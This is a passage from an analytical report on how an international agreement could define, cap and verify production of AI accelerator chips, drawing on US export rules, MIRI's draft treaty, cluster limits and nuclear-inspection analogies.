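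The other weakness was that a foundry might see only part of the product. Suppose a customer orders 5 nm dies of 200 square millimetres. Independent estimates put that process at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so each die has about 27.6 billion, which is below the new limit. But an OSAT could later put four of them in one package with HBM, for a total of about 110 billion transistors. The January rule therefore counts the transistors in the whole package. If neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT does the packaging, nobody can use the count to rebut the presumption.

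A foundry had recently lost track of its dies. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei accelerator, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

### The count for real chips

Nobody counts the transistors one by one for this rule. BIS defines an approximate count for each die:

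approximate count = transistors the process node can fit per square millimetre × die area

The counts for all dies in the package are then added. The table applies the formula to four chips, using approximate die areas and independent density estimates of 138 million for the 5 nm family and 200 million for 3 nm. The last column gives the designer's published count.

| Chip | Use | Area (mm²) | Count by the formula | Published count |
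|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | 104 | 21 billion | 19 billion |
| Apple M1 Max | Large laptops | 432 | 60 billion | 57 billion |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | 750 | 104 billion | 92 billion |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | 814 | 112 billion | 80 billion |

The formula gives higher figures because designers rarely fill a die at the greatest possible density, but a foundry can apply it without looking at a confidential design. It turns the limit into a maximum area for each node. A package can contain about 330 square millimetres of 7 nm silicon, 217 of 5 nm or 150 of 3 nm before it reaches 30 billion transistors.

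The result depends heavily on the density estimate. Apple's M4, a processor for tablets and thin laptops, has 28 billion transistors by Apple's count and an area of about 165 square millimetres. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre it would count as 33 billion and exceed the limit, while at 180 million it would count as 29.7 billion and stay under it. AMD reports 53.9 billion transistors on the 357-square-millimetre die of its RX 9070 XT gaming card, or 151 million per square millimetre, which is higher than the estimate for the 5 nm family. An agreement would have to fix a density for each process, and foundries and their customers would have reason to argue for low figures.

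A more serious difficulty is the number of civilian chips above 30 billion by any method of counting. These are published figures, and none of the products contains HBM:

| Product | Use | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | Gaming PCs | 31 billion |
| Apple M3 Pro | Laptops | 37 billion |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | Gaming PCs | 46 billion |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | Gaming PCs | 54 billion |
| Nvidia Thor | Cars | 77 billion |
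| AMD Epyc, 2022 generation | Ordinary servers | about 90 billion |
| Apple M3 Max | Laptops | 92 billion |
| Apple M3 Ultra | Desktop computers | 184 billion |

Apple, AMD and Nvidia are approved designers, so they can sell these chips without relying on the transistor count. If an unapproved designer sold the same chips, none would qualify under the 2026 transistor limit, and only the two smallest would qualify under the limits for later years.

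The M3 Max has more transistors than an H100, but a rough calculation from its graphics speed puts its TPP at only about a thirtieth of the H100's. Apple uses some of those transistors for general-purpose processor cores, graphics and video circuits, whereas Nvidia devotes much more of the H100 to matrix arithmetic. Transistor count is therefore a poor guide to a chip's value for AI.

Chips below the limit can also be useful for AI. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip, which is plausible for the products that companies have chosen to sell. But a designer trying to get around a cap could make a different product. At the H100's performance density, 217 square millimetres of 5 nm silicon would have a TPP of

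217 × 19.4 ≈ 4,200

Four such chips would slightly exceed one H100, and each would be in the upper tier of the American controls. The transistor count is a looser limit than a TPP of 1,600, which would require ten chips to match an H100.

Nvidia has also increased performance per transistor. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors, while Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors, has about 417 per billion. At Rubin's ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of 12,500, or four-fifths of the H100's. Little of that gain is in 16-bit arithmetic, so it matters most to developers who can train with number formats shorter than 16 bits.

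Lowering the limit would soon affect phones. Apple's main phone processor grew from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, or about 17 percent a year. The limit for chips without HBM is scheduled to rise from 30 billion in 2026 to 40 billion in 2029, or about 10 percent a year. If phone processors resumed their earlier growth, they would eventually exceed even the rising limit.

### The November 2026 rule

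The United States has since reduced the role of the count. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for restricting remote access to data centres, also changed how the Bureau of Industry and Security treats foundry orders. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the agency wanted to stop Chinese companies that could not buy advanced accelerators from having foundries outside China make chips they had designed themselves.

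According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries and outsourced packaging and test companies (OSATs) can no longer use a transistor count to rebut the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the countries in US export-control groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. Designers covered by this rule must generally be approved or authorized. Foundries also need a licence to ship an upper-tier chip to any destination if its designer, from any country, is neither approved nor authorized.

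In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the XRing O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. It has 19 billion transistors, as many as Apple's A17 Pro. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC or an approved OSAT could clear the chip based on its transistor count. A company with headquarters in China cannot be approved or authorized, so TSMC now appears to need a licence to ship such a chip. Apple's processor, which TSMC also makes, does not need one.

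### What industry objected to

Chip companies had asked for clearer rules, and BIS describes the January 2025 foundry rule as a response to comments on the earlier controls, which commonly requested guidance on how to check a customer's chips. BIS published it within days of the AI Diffusion Rule, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the two as parts of one effort to cut off China's access to advanced computing. The loudest protests, from industry and allied governments, were against the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system, as Morrison Foerster recounts. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the foundry rule stayed in force.

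Complaints about the November 2026 version are more specific to factories. Holland & Knight warns of a significant compliance burden across the supply chain and immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips. Israeli companies cannot be authorized, so these designers must either be on the approved list or get a licence for each transaction. Foundries must also check where a customer is located and who ultimately owns it.

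*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports fears in South Korea that restricting the approved packagers' route will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. It describes the route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. Samsung and several smaller Korean companies are on the approved list, but their assurance is no longer enough to clear chips for designers in the affected countries.

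An export control can favour trusted companies because one government decides whom to trust. The United States and China would probably both be parties to a production cap, and neither would let the other compile the list of trusted designers. Without such a list, a limit of 30 billion transistors would put many laptops and gaming cards in the same class as the H100.

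## Writing the definition: one number, several numbers or a limit on clusters

Every chip property that could serve as a threshold either misses some AI accelerators or catches some consumer products, so an agreement's effect depends heavily on how it words its limits. The agreement can set one number, such as a maximum TPP, or combine several properties so that one covers products another misses. It can also limit how much computing power anyone may gather without inspection, rather than draw a line between chips.

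A single number is the easiest definition to negotiate and check, but designers can tailor their products to it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the countries that signed it soon built a class of cruisers to those figures. Nvidia similarly designed the H20 to stay within US export limits.

### A combined rule and six products

A rule that joins its conditions with "and" covers only chips that meet all of them. Few civil products will, but a designer can avoid the rule by making a chip that fails one condition. If the rule uses "or" instead, it covers any chip that meets at least one condition, which makes it harder to avoid but brings in more civil products.

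A drafter might start with four conditions: a process node of 16/14 nm or newer, a TPP of at least 4,800, HBM in the package and at least 30 billion transistors. The table applies them to three AI accelerators and three other products.

| Product | Use | Node | TPP | HBM | Transistors | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | AI | 5 nm | 15,824 | yes | 80 billion | 4 |
| Nvidia H20 | AI | 5 nm | 2,368 | yes | 80 billion | 3 |
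| Groq's first chip | AI | 14 nm | 6,000 | no | 27 billion | 2 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | 5 nm | 6,704 | no | 92 billion | 3 |
| Apple M3 Max | Laptops | 3 nm | about 500 | no | 92 billion | 2 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | Scientific supercomputers | 7 nm | about 200 | yes | 9 billion | 2 |

The number of conditions met does not separate the two groups. The H20 ties with a gaming card, and Groq's chip ties with a laptop processor. Every version of the rule therefore makes mistakes:

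| A chip is capped if it meets | Accelerators missed | Other products caught |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | H20, Groq | none |
| At least three | Groq | RTX 5090 |
| At least two | none | RTX 5090, M3 Max, A64FX |
| The HBM or the TPP condition | none | RTX 5090, A64FX |

A better rule could cap any chip at 16/14 nm or newer that has either HBM and a TPP of at least 1,600, or a TPP of at least 4,800 with any kind of memory. This rule covers all three accelerators and exempts the A64FX, so the RTX 5090 is the only false alarm. Raising the 4,800 threshold to 7,000 would exempt the RTX 5090, but it would also exempt Groq's chip, which has a lower TPP. A drafter who worries about pooled gaming cards might prefer to keep the RTX 5090 covered.

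This rule fits six existing products, but a designer who knew the rule could build a new chip that falls just within its limits. A chip with GDDR memory and a TPP of 4,799 would be legal, and four of them together would exceed the TPP of one H100. More conditions would narrow such gaps, but each would give the parties another number to measure, dispute and update.

### MIRI's two answers

MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, has given two different answers on whether a line separates AI chips from other chips. The treaty notes that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 describe AI chips as "easily differentiated" from phone chips by their HBM and matrix circuits. Two months later, Scher and colleagues wrote in their draft agreement that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and others, though the draft's notes on chip production repeat the "easily differentiated"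 sentence.

Both statements can be true because they concern different tasks. An inspector who finds an H100 and an iPhone processor in the same factory can easily tell them apart. A treaty has to classify every product in between, including those that companies will design after reading the treaty.

The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, including GPUs, TPUs and NPUs, and the definition may extend to other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. Such a definition is hard to write because nearly every new phone processor contains an NPU, which is a block of matrix circuits. Scher and colleagues leave the precise wording to an annex that negotiators would write later.

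They do set a number for a wider class, "advanced computer chips", which covers chips made on a 28 nm or newer process. Members could trade the non-AI chips in this class freely among themselves but would need authorisation to sell them to outsiders. Phone and laptop makers in member countries could carry on much as before.

The draft lets its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that owners can replace ageing chips and expand modestly but no country can stockpile chips before withdrawing. The council could not apply this cap without the missing annex, because there would be no agreed definition of which chips count toward it.

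### Sixteen H100s

For rules on chip use, Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting clusters. Owners would have to declare any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Smaller groups could stay where they are.

The capacity limit is a combined TPP of 253,184 (16 × 15,824). It follows from the draft's limits on training, which require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. With 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed, 16 H100s perform

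16 × 1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second

At that rate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, they would need 18 days and five years. An owner below the limit could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but would need years to reach the prohibited level. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which few individuals would spend.

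The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes (16 × 80) is meant to prevent illicit training spread over several sites. Under DiLoCo, each site needs a full copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with 80 billion weights. The limit also restricts the use of chips like the H20, which has little speed but a lot of memory. An owner could gather 106 H20s before reaching the capacity limit, but only 13 before reaching the memory limit.

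The limit also causes false alarms. Apple has sold desktop computers with the M3 Ultra processor and 512 gigabytes of memory, shared between the processor and graphics circuits. Three of them would exceed 1,280 gigabytes if shared memory counts as accelerator memory, a term the draft does not define. Two of Qualcomm's AI200 cards would also exceed the limit, though covering them is closer to its purpose.

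The draft treats machines as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners have networked them to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower. That is still broadly true, although a Swiss provider has sold 25-gigabit lines to households since 2021. A network card linking AI servers typically carries 400 gigabits a second, so this threshold separates ordinary data-centre networks from ordinary internet lines quite well.

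It does not separate training from other work, since Google has trained a model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five weeks. Matching a single-site run of that size would take them about nine weeks if they lost as much efficiency as Epoch AI estimates for 20 sites. The chips would cost about $10 million. Linking the sites this way would be illegal because they work on a task together, but inspectors would first have to discover it. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100s, but they hesitate to go lower because small clusters are hard to find.

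### Finding small clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden cluster must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one researcher's test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

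These results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could perhaps conceal a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. They cite Epoch AI's finding that public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but perhaps a million are not.

Satellites won't find 16 H100s, so a limit that low depends on tracking chips from the factory to the buyer. Inspectors would then still need a line between the chips they track and the chips they don't. Koopmanschap and Barten would track only AI accelerators and leave gaming cards to later research. Scher and colleagues propose that governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which would exempt a sale of two RTX 5090s.

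Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts cluster limits into an equivalent number of H100s, based on the chip's 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Clusters monitored or licensed above | Clusters prohibited above |
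|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 16 H100s | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

The strictest and loosest limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000. The uranium dispute is narrower, over whether the line belongs at 10, 12 or 20 percent, because both sides start from the same critical masses. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how much training makes a model dangerous.

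### The American limit of 12 million TPP

An American limit on gathered computing power is already in force. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller of controlled chips needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s). National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would exceed this threshold. The threshold is about 47 times as high as the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and the American government can grant licences to exceed it.

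An operator cannot lower the total by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the total covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones. Like the third test in MIRI's draft, this definition depends on what the machines do together and sets no minimum connection speed.

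The limit applies to the computing power that certain customers can use, which may be a small part of a data centre's total. A chip seller therefore has to obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the operator refuses, the government presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. An operator that later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs permission for chips it already has. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, is exempt if the operator files a report, according to Holland & Knight.

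The rule still depends on a line between controlled and uncontrolled chips, because it requires a licence only for products on the control list. A data centre built entirely from RTX 5070 gaming cards would not need a licence, even if it had the roughly 6,100 cards needed to reach 12 million TPP. The rule also exempts data centres in the United States, which a treaty between equals could not do.

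### Counting capacity instead of chips

A production cap could use the same method and limit the total TPP that factories make each year. Designers would then gain nothing by packing more speed into each chip or by dividing a fast chip into slow ones. Nuclear inspectors already use a graded count. The IAEA measures some of its safeguards work in "effective kilograms", and for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more the formula is

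effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × (fraction of uranium-235)<sup>2</sup>

A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.16 effective kilograms. The same mass of uranium counts as 4 effective kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and 81 at 90 percent. The amount rises smoothly with enrichment, without a jump at 20 percent.

A graded count for chips would still need a lower cut-off. The matrix circuits in Apple's A17 Pro perform 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 280. If the roughly 250 million phone processors that TSMC can make on its 3 nm process in 2026 each had that TPP, they would add up to

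250 million × 280 / 15,824 ≈ 4.4 million H100s

Phones would use up a large part of any cap unless the agreement excluded them. But if it excluded chips below a certain TPP, designers could build accelerators just under that limit.

Limits on total capacity or on clusters restore the equivalent of Hafstad's mass limit, which uranium controls lost. Hafstad's limit applied to everything a country held, but MIRI's draft applies its limit to each cluster, so a country could have thousands of unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s. Chips in different buildings can work together without being moved, whereas small amounts of uranium are harmless until someone brings them together. A cap on national production or holdings would be closer to Hafstad's limit.

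### How long the numbers last

The United States has tried before to base export controls on computer speed. In the 1990s, it measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required licences above a limit. These were the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India:

| Announced | Military buyers | Civil buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
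| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years as officials followed the market. In 1999, Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the old limit of 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that were faster than any single machine the rules restricted. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

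In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 report on these controls, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that a workable limit has to be higher than the speed of machines too widespread to control, but lower than the speed needed for the most worrying military applications. Once machines that widespread are fast enough for those applications, no limit can meet both conditions.

For AI chips, both bounds are moving toward each other. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, the price of a cluster at MIRI's limit would fall from $500,000 to about $135,000 in five years, and more small companies and laboratories would reach the limit by accident. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips already exceed the capacity limit. Owners would press for a higher limit, as they did in the 1990s.

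Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations with 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years and with 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five. Sixteen H100s would take two years to do the original run but could do the smallest one in three days.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a hundredfold fall, enough to bring a prohibited run down to the level where approval starts, would take three to eight years. Their estimate is based on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what a current model can do. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured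 progress appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, small clusters will become dangerous later than the threefold rate suggests.

Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that produces better algorithms, partly to slow this trend. If there were no such ban, or if it failed, the parties would have to keep lowering their limits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits fall, the search for hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

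### Who can change a limit, and in which direction

American officials can change their limits quickly and have both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026 they relaxed the policy on sales of H200s to China, and in November they restricted remote access. The November rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The transistor limit in the foundry rule is already scheduled to rise.

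The agency that publishes a limit may not be the one that decides it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Courts could also affect the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

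In late 1997, Congress began requiring the president to send it a report and wait 180 days before raising the computer limit. Faster machines were on sale by the time a new limit took effect, and in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits or the size of permitted clusters at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. This procedure does not cover the definition of AI chips, so a veto could block a new definition before it took effect.

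Either government could therefore block a higher limit that the other wanted for its industry, which would protect the agreement from drift like that of the 1990s. But either could also block a lower limit. The old one would then stay in force, and as algorithms improved, developers could train more capable models without exceeding it.

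## Checking which class a finished chip belongs to

Once the parties agree on a definition, an inspector has to be able to tell whether a finished chip counts toward the cap, whatever its maker claims. Nuclear inspectors routinely make this kind of decision about uranium, and their methods set a high standard.

### How inspectors measure enrichment

The quickest method is to hold a gamma-ray detector against the container for two to five minutes. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 185.7 kiloelectronvolts. Uranium also absorbs these rays, so only those from the outer layer (about 1.5 cm deep in the compound that enrichment plants handle) reach the detector. The count therefore depends on the enrichment, not on how much uranium the container holds.

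The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the accuracy that inspectors should achieve under normal working conditions. For reactor fuel enriched to between 2 and 5 percent, the typical error of a gamma reading is about 2 to 7 percent of the result. With a 7 percent error, a reading of 4 percent fuel would be off by about 0.3 percentage points, still far below the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium. Some of the error comes from the container. Misjudging the thickness of a steel wall by 0.1 mm shifts the result by about 1 percent, so inspectors measure the wall with ultrasound.

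When the enrichment is close to the limit, inspectors send a few grams to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight. The target error for low-enriched uranium is 0.14 percent of the result. For fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, that is about 0.03 percentage points, much less than the 0.25-point gap to the 20 percent limit. A gamma reading with a 2 percent error could be off by 0.4 points, which is too much to show whether the fuel is below the limit. The laboratory test uses up the sample, but the owner loses only those few grams.

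Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to pick up dust. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, this works because every nuclear process releases traces of material, however well the operator seals it. Wagman explains in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* that the IAEA relabels each sample to hide its origin and sends it to at least two laboratories. The laboratories need a few days to analyse individual particles, or three to four weeks to dissolve and analyse a whole cloth. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) calls current particle methods expensive and time-consuming, but they can reveal enrichment that a plant never declared.

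Chip factories leave no dust that would reveal how fast their products are. An inspector has to examine the chips themselves.

### From X-ray to electron microscope

Laboratories rarely publish their prices, so the costs and times below are rough estimates for one chip.

| Check | What it shows | Cost | Time | Chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the package | Arrangement of dies and memory stacks | Hundreds of dollars | Hours | Yes |
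| Opening the package | Area of each die | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | One or two days | No |
| Electron microscopy | Process node, stacked layers | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | No |
| Mapping the whole die | Number of matrix units, estimated transistor count | Tens of thousands of dollars | Weeks | No |
| Benchmark | A speed the chip can reach | Tens of dollars, given a test server | Minutes to hours | Yes |

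The markings on a package are only the maker's claim, so the inspection starts with an X-ray. In an accelerator, this would show whether HBM stacks sit beside the processor. Computed tomography combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional model. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) used it in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* to estimate the size of the memory dies in a Huawei phone.

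For some products, the class depends more on the memory packaged with the processor than on the processor itself. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die but different memory, with bandwidths of 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second respectively. A limit of 1.9 terabytes a second would permit the 950PR but restrict the 950DT, and an inspector who looked only at the compute die could not tell them apart.

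A laboratory has to dissolve or grind away a chip's package to measure the dies, and die area alone is a poor guide to the chip's class. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer 950 has two of about 400 each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to get more working ones from each wafer.

An electron microscope can establish a chip's process node. Before December 2025, observers had spent months guessing whether Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved 7 nm chip. About two weeks after the phone went on sale, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that the chip was made with N+3, the latest version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process, and was clearly less dense than 5 nm chips from TSMC and Samsung.

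Ahmad and Wagner later cut thin slices through the same type of processor. They found gates 57 nm apart in rows 228 nm high, and calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. The same method gave 107.7 million for a cheap phone chip made with TSMC's 6 nm process.

Their work also shows that relying on a single measurement can mislead. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake, although Intel's process is far ahead overall. A treaty that defined nodes by this distance alone would rank the two processes in the wrong order. The slices also could not show whether a factory had used EUV or DUV light, so an inspector could not enforce an EUV ban by examining the chip alone. One slice missed its target and went through memory circuits instead. These problems would matter to an agreement that had to separate 7 nm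 from 5 nm, but they would hardly affect a boundary near 16 nm, where the inspector mainly has to see whether the transistors have fins.

### Estimating transistors and matrix units

Inspectors could reuse the American foundry rule's formula for transistor count, density times die area. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres:

140 × 113.4 million ≈ 15.9 billion

The true figure is probably lower. Ahmad and Wagner found that the chip's larger caches, which are built-in memory, reached only 62 to 66 percent of the maximum possible density.

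Stacking causes an error in the other direction. Ahmad and Wagner describe Huawei's Logic Folding, in which engineers split a block of logic across several dies and bond them face to face. If a chip the size of the Kirin 9030 had two full layers, an inspector who measured it from above would still calculate a maximum of 15.9 billion transistors. The true maximum would be 31.8 billion, above the American foundry limit of 30 billion. Cutting through the chip would reveal the second layer.

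Speed is harder to estimate than transistor count, but matrix units help because they form repeated blocks that stand out in an image of the die. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks with four matrix units each. Every unit can do 512 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and the chip runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second:

144 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1,079 trillion operations per second

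Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 17,270. The official figure is 15,824 because Nvidia switches on only 132 of the 144 blocks. Nvidia publishes what each unit can do and the clock speed. For an unfamiliar chip, an inspector could count the blocks but would have to infer those two things from the blocks' size and from tests on a working sample.

### Teardowns of Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips are a realistic test, since Huawei had good reason to hide where they came from. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* relied on photographs of the Ascend 910B's die and reported a belief that SMIC had made it. In October 2024, TechInsights contradicted this when it found a TSMC die. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the firm had bought an accelerator card and ground down its processor to reach the die. The photographs may have misled people, or Huawei may have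 used dies from both foundries. If Huawei used both, each finding would be correct only for the sample examined, not for the product as a whole.

By late August 2025, TechInsights (2025) had obtained the newer 910C and completed its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples, with an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently. The dispute matters for a production cap because a die from an old stockpile and one made last month can be identical. Packages often carry a date code, but the packager prints it.

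Units of the same product can also contain different parts. Ahmad and Wagner bought several phones of the same Huawei model and found Samsung memory in some and memory from the Chinese company CXMT in others. Huawei has since announced a successor to the Kirin 9030 that it says contains no American-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). A teardown of one phone could disprove such a claim but could not confirm it for every phone.

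A working chip also doesn't show how many others failed. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights argues that N+3 is unsuitable for large AI chips because too few would work. It inferred this from a much smaller phone processor, and the teardown did not measure yield.

### Why a benchmark gives only a lower bound

A speed test is cheap and leaves the chip intact. The inspector has the chip multiply two large tables of numbers and divides the operations by the time taken. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, the work is

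2 × 16,384<sup>3</sup> ≈ 8.8 trillion operations

If an H100 took 12.7 milliseconds, its speed would be about 693 trillion operations a second, giving a measured TPP of about 11,100. The official figure is over 40 percent higher. Delays in fetching data, power limits and imperfect software can all cause such a gap, and better software often raises the score. A result above the agreed limit proves that the chip is subject to the cap, but a chip that scores below the limit may still be subject to it.

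The inspector usually also depends on the maker for the driver, the software that lets other programs use the chip. A dishonest maker could supply a slow driver, or write firmware that slows the chip when it detects a test. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars that cut their emissions when they detected a test. If the maker has kept a fast 4-bit mode secret, the inspector cannot test it, even though it would count toward the chip's TPP.

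A benchmark gives a lower estimate of a chip's performance and a die image gives an upper one, and the two can be far apart. As sold, an H20 cannot score above its rated TPP of 2,368. It appears to use the same die design as the H100, so counting its matrix units would give an estimate of up to 17,270. Limits of 4,800 and 10,000 both fall between those figures, so under either limit the chip's class depends on whether anyone can restore the missing speed.

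### Disabled units and the upgrade test

Besides disabling defective blocks, chipmakers disable working parts of a die to sell one design at several prices. Whether the change is permanent depends on the method.

A unit that the designer left out of the layout cannot be added to a finished chip. The factory can disable a unit that is present by burning out tiny fuses on the die during testing. The chip reads these fuses when it starts and leaves the corresponding units off. Software cannot repair a burnt fuse, but that keeps a unit off only if the fuses control the circuits directly. If firmware reads them and controls which units switch on, new firmware could ignore the fuses.

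Limits on clock speed, power or a particular kind of arithmetic are often set in firmware or drivers, which the maker can replace with an update. Owners of some consumer processors and graphics cards have restored disabled parts or bypassed software limits. On newer chips, firmware usually needs the maker's digital signature, which prevents most owners from modifying it, but a government could still order the maker to sign an unrestricted version.

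Hardware-enforced fuses could pass the upgrade test, but firmware limits fail it because an owner may need only a software file to remove them. The safest rule would count every matrix unit on the die unless the maker could show that it had permanently disabled that unit.

That rule would affect gaming cards. Nvidia switches on 170 of the 192 processing blocks on the RTX 5090's die. With all 192 on, the card's TPP would rise from 6,704 to about 7,570 (6,704 × 192 / 170), so a limit of 7,000 would no longer exempt it. The rule would also count defective blocks that could never work.

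A maker could avoid this by showing inspectors how its fuses work. A microscope can reveal a burnt fuse, but finding a secret bypass among tens of billions of transistors is harder. People may be a better source of evidence, since some engineers would have to know about a bypass. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production.

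### The foundry's view and its secrets

A foundry knows a chip's process node and die size, and it also holds the masks, the patterned plates that carry the image of each layer. An advanced design needs dozens of masks costing millions of dollars, so a maker does not change them casually. All dies made from one set of masks have the same circuits. Inspectors could therefore examine a few samples thoroughly, register the masks, and then check that later wafers came from the same set. Adding matrix units would require new masks.

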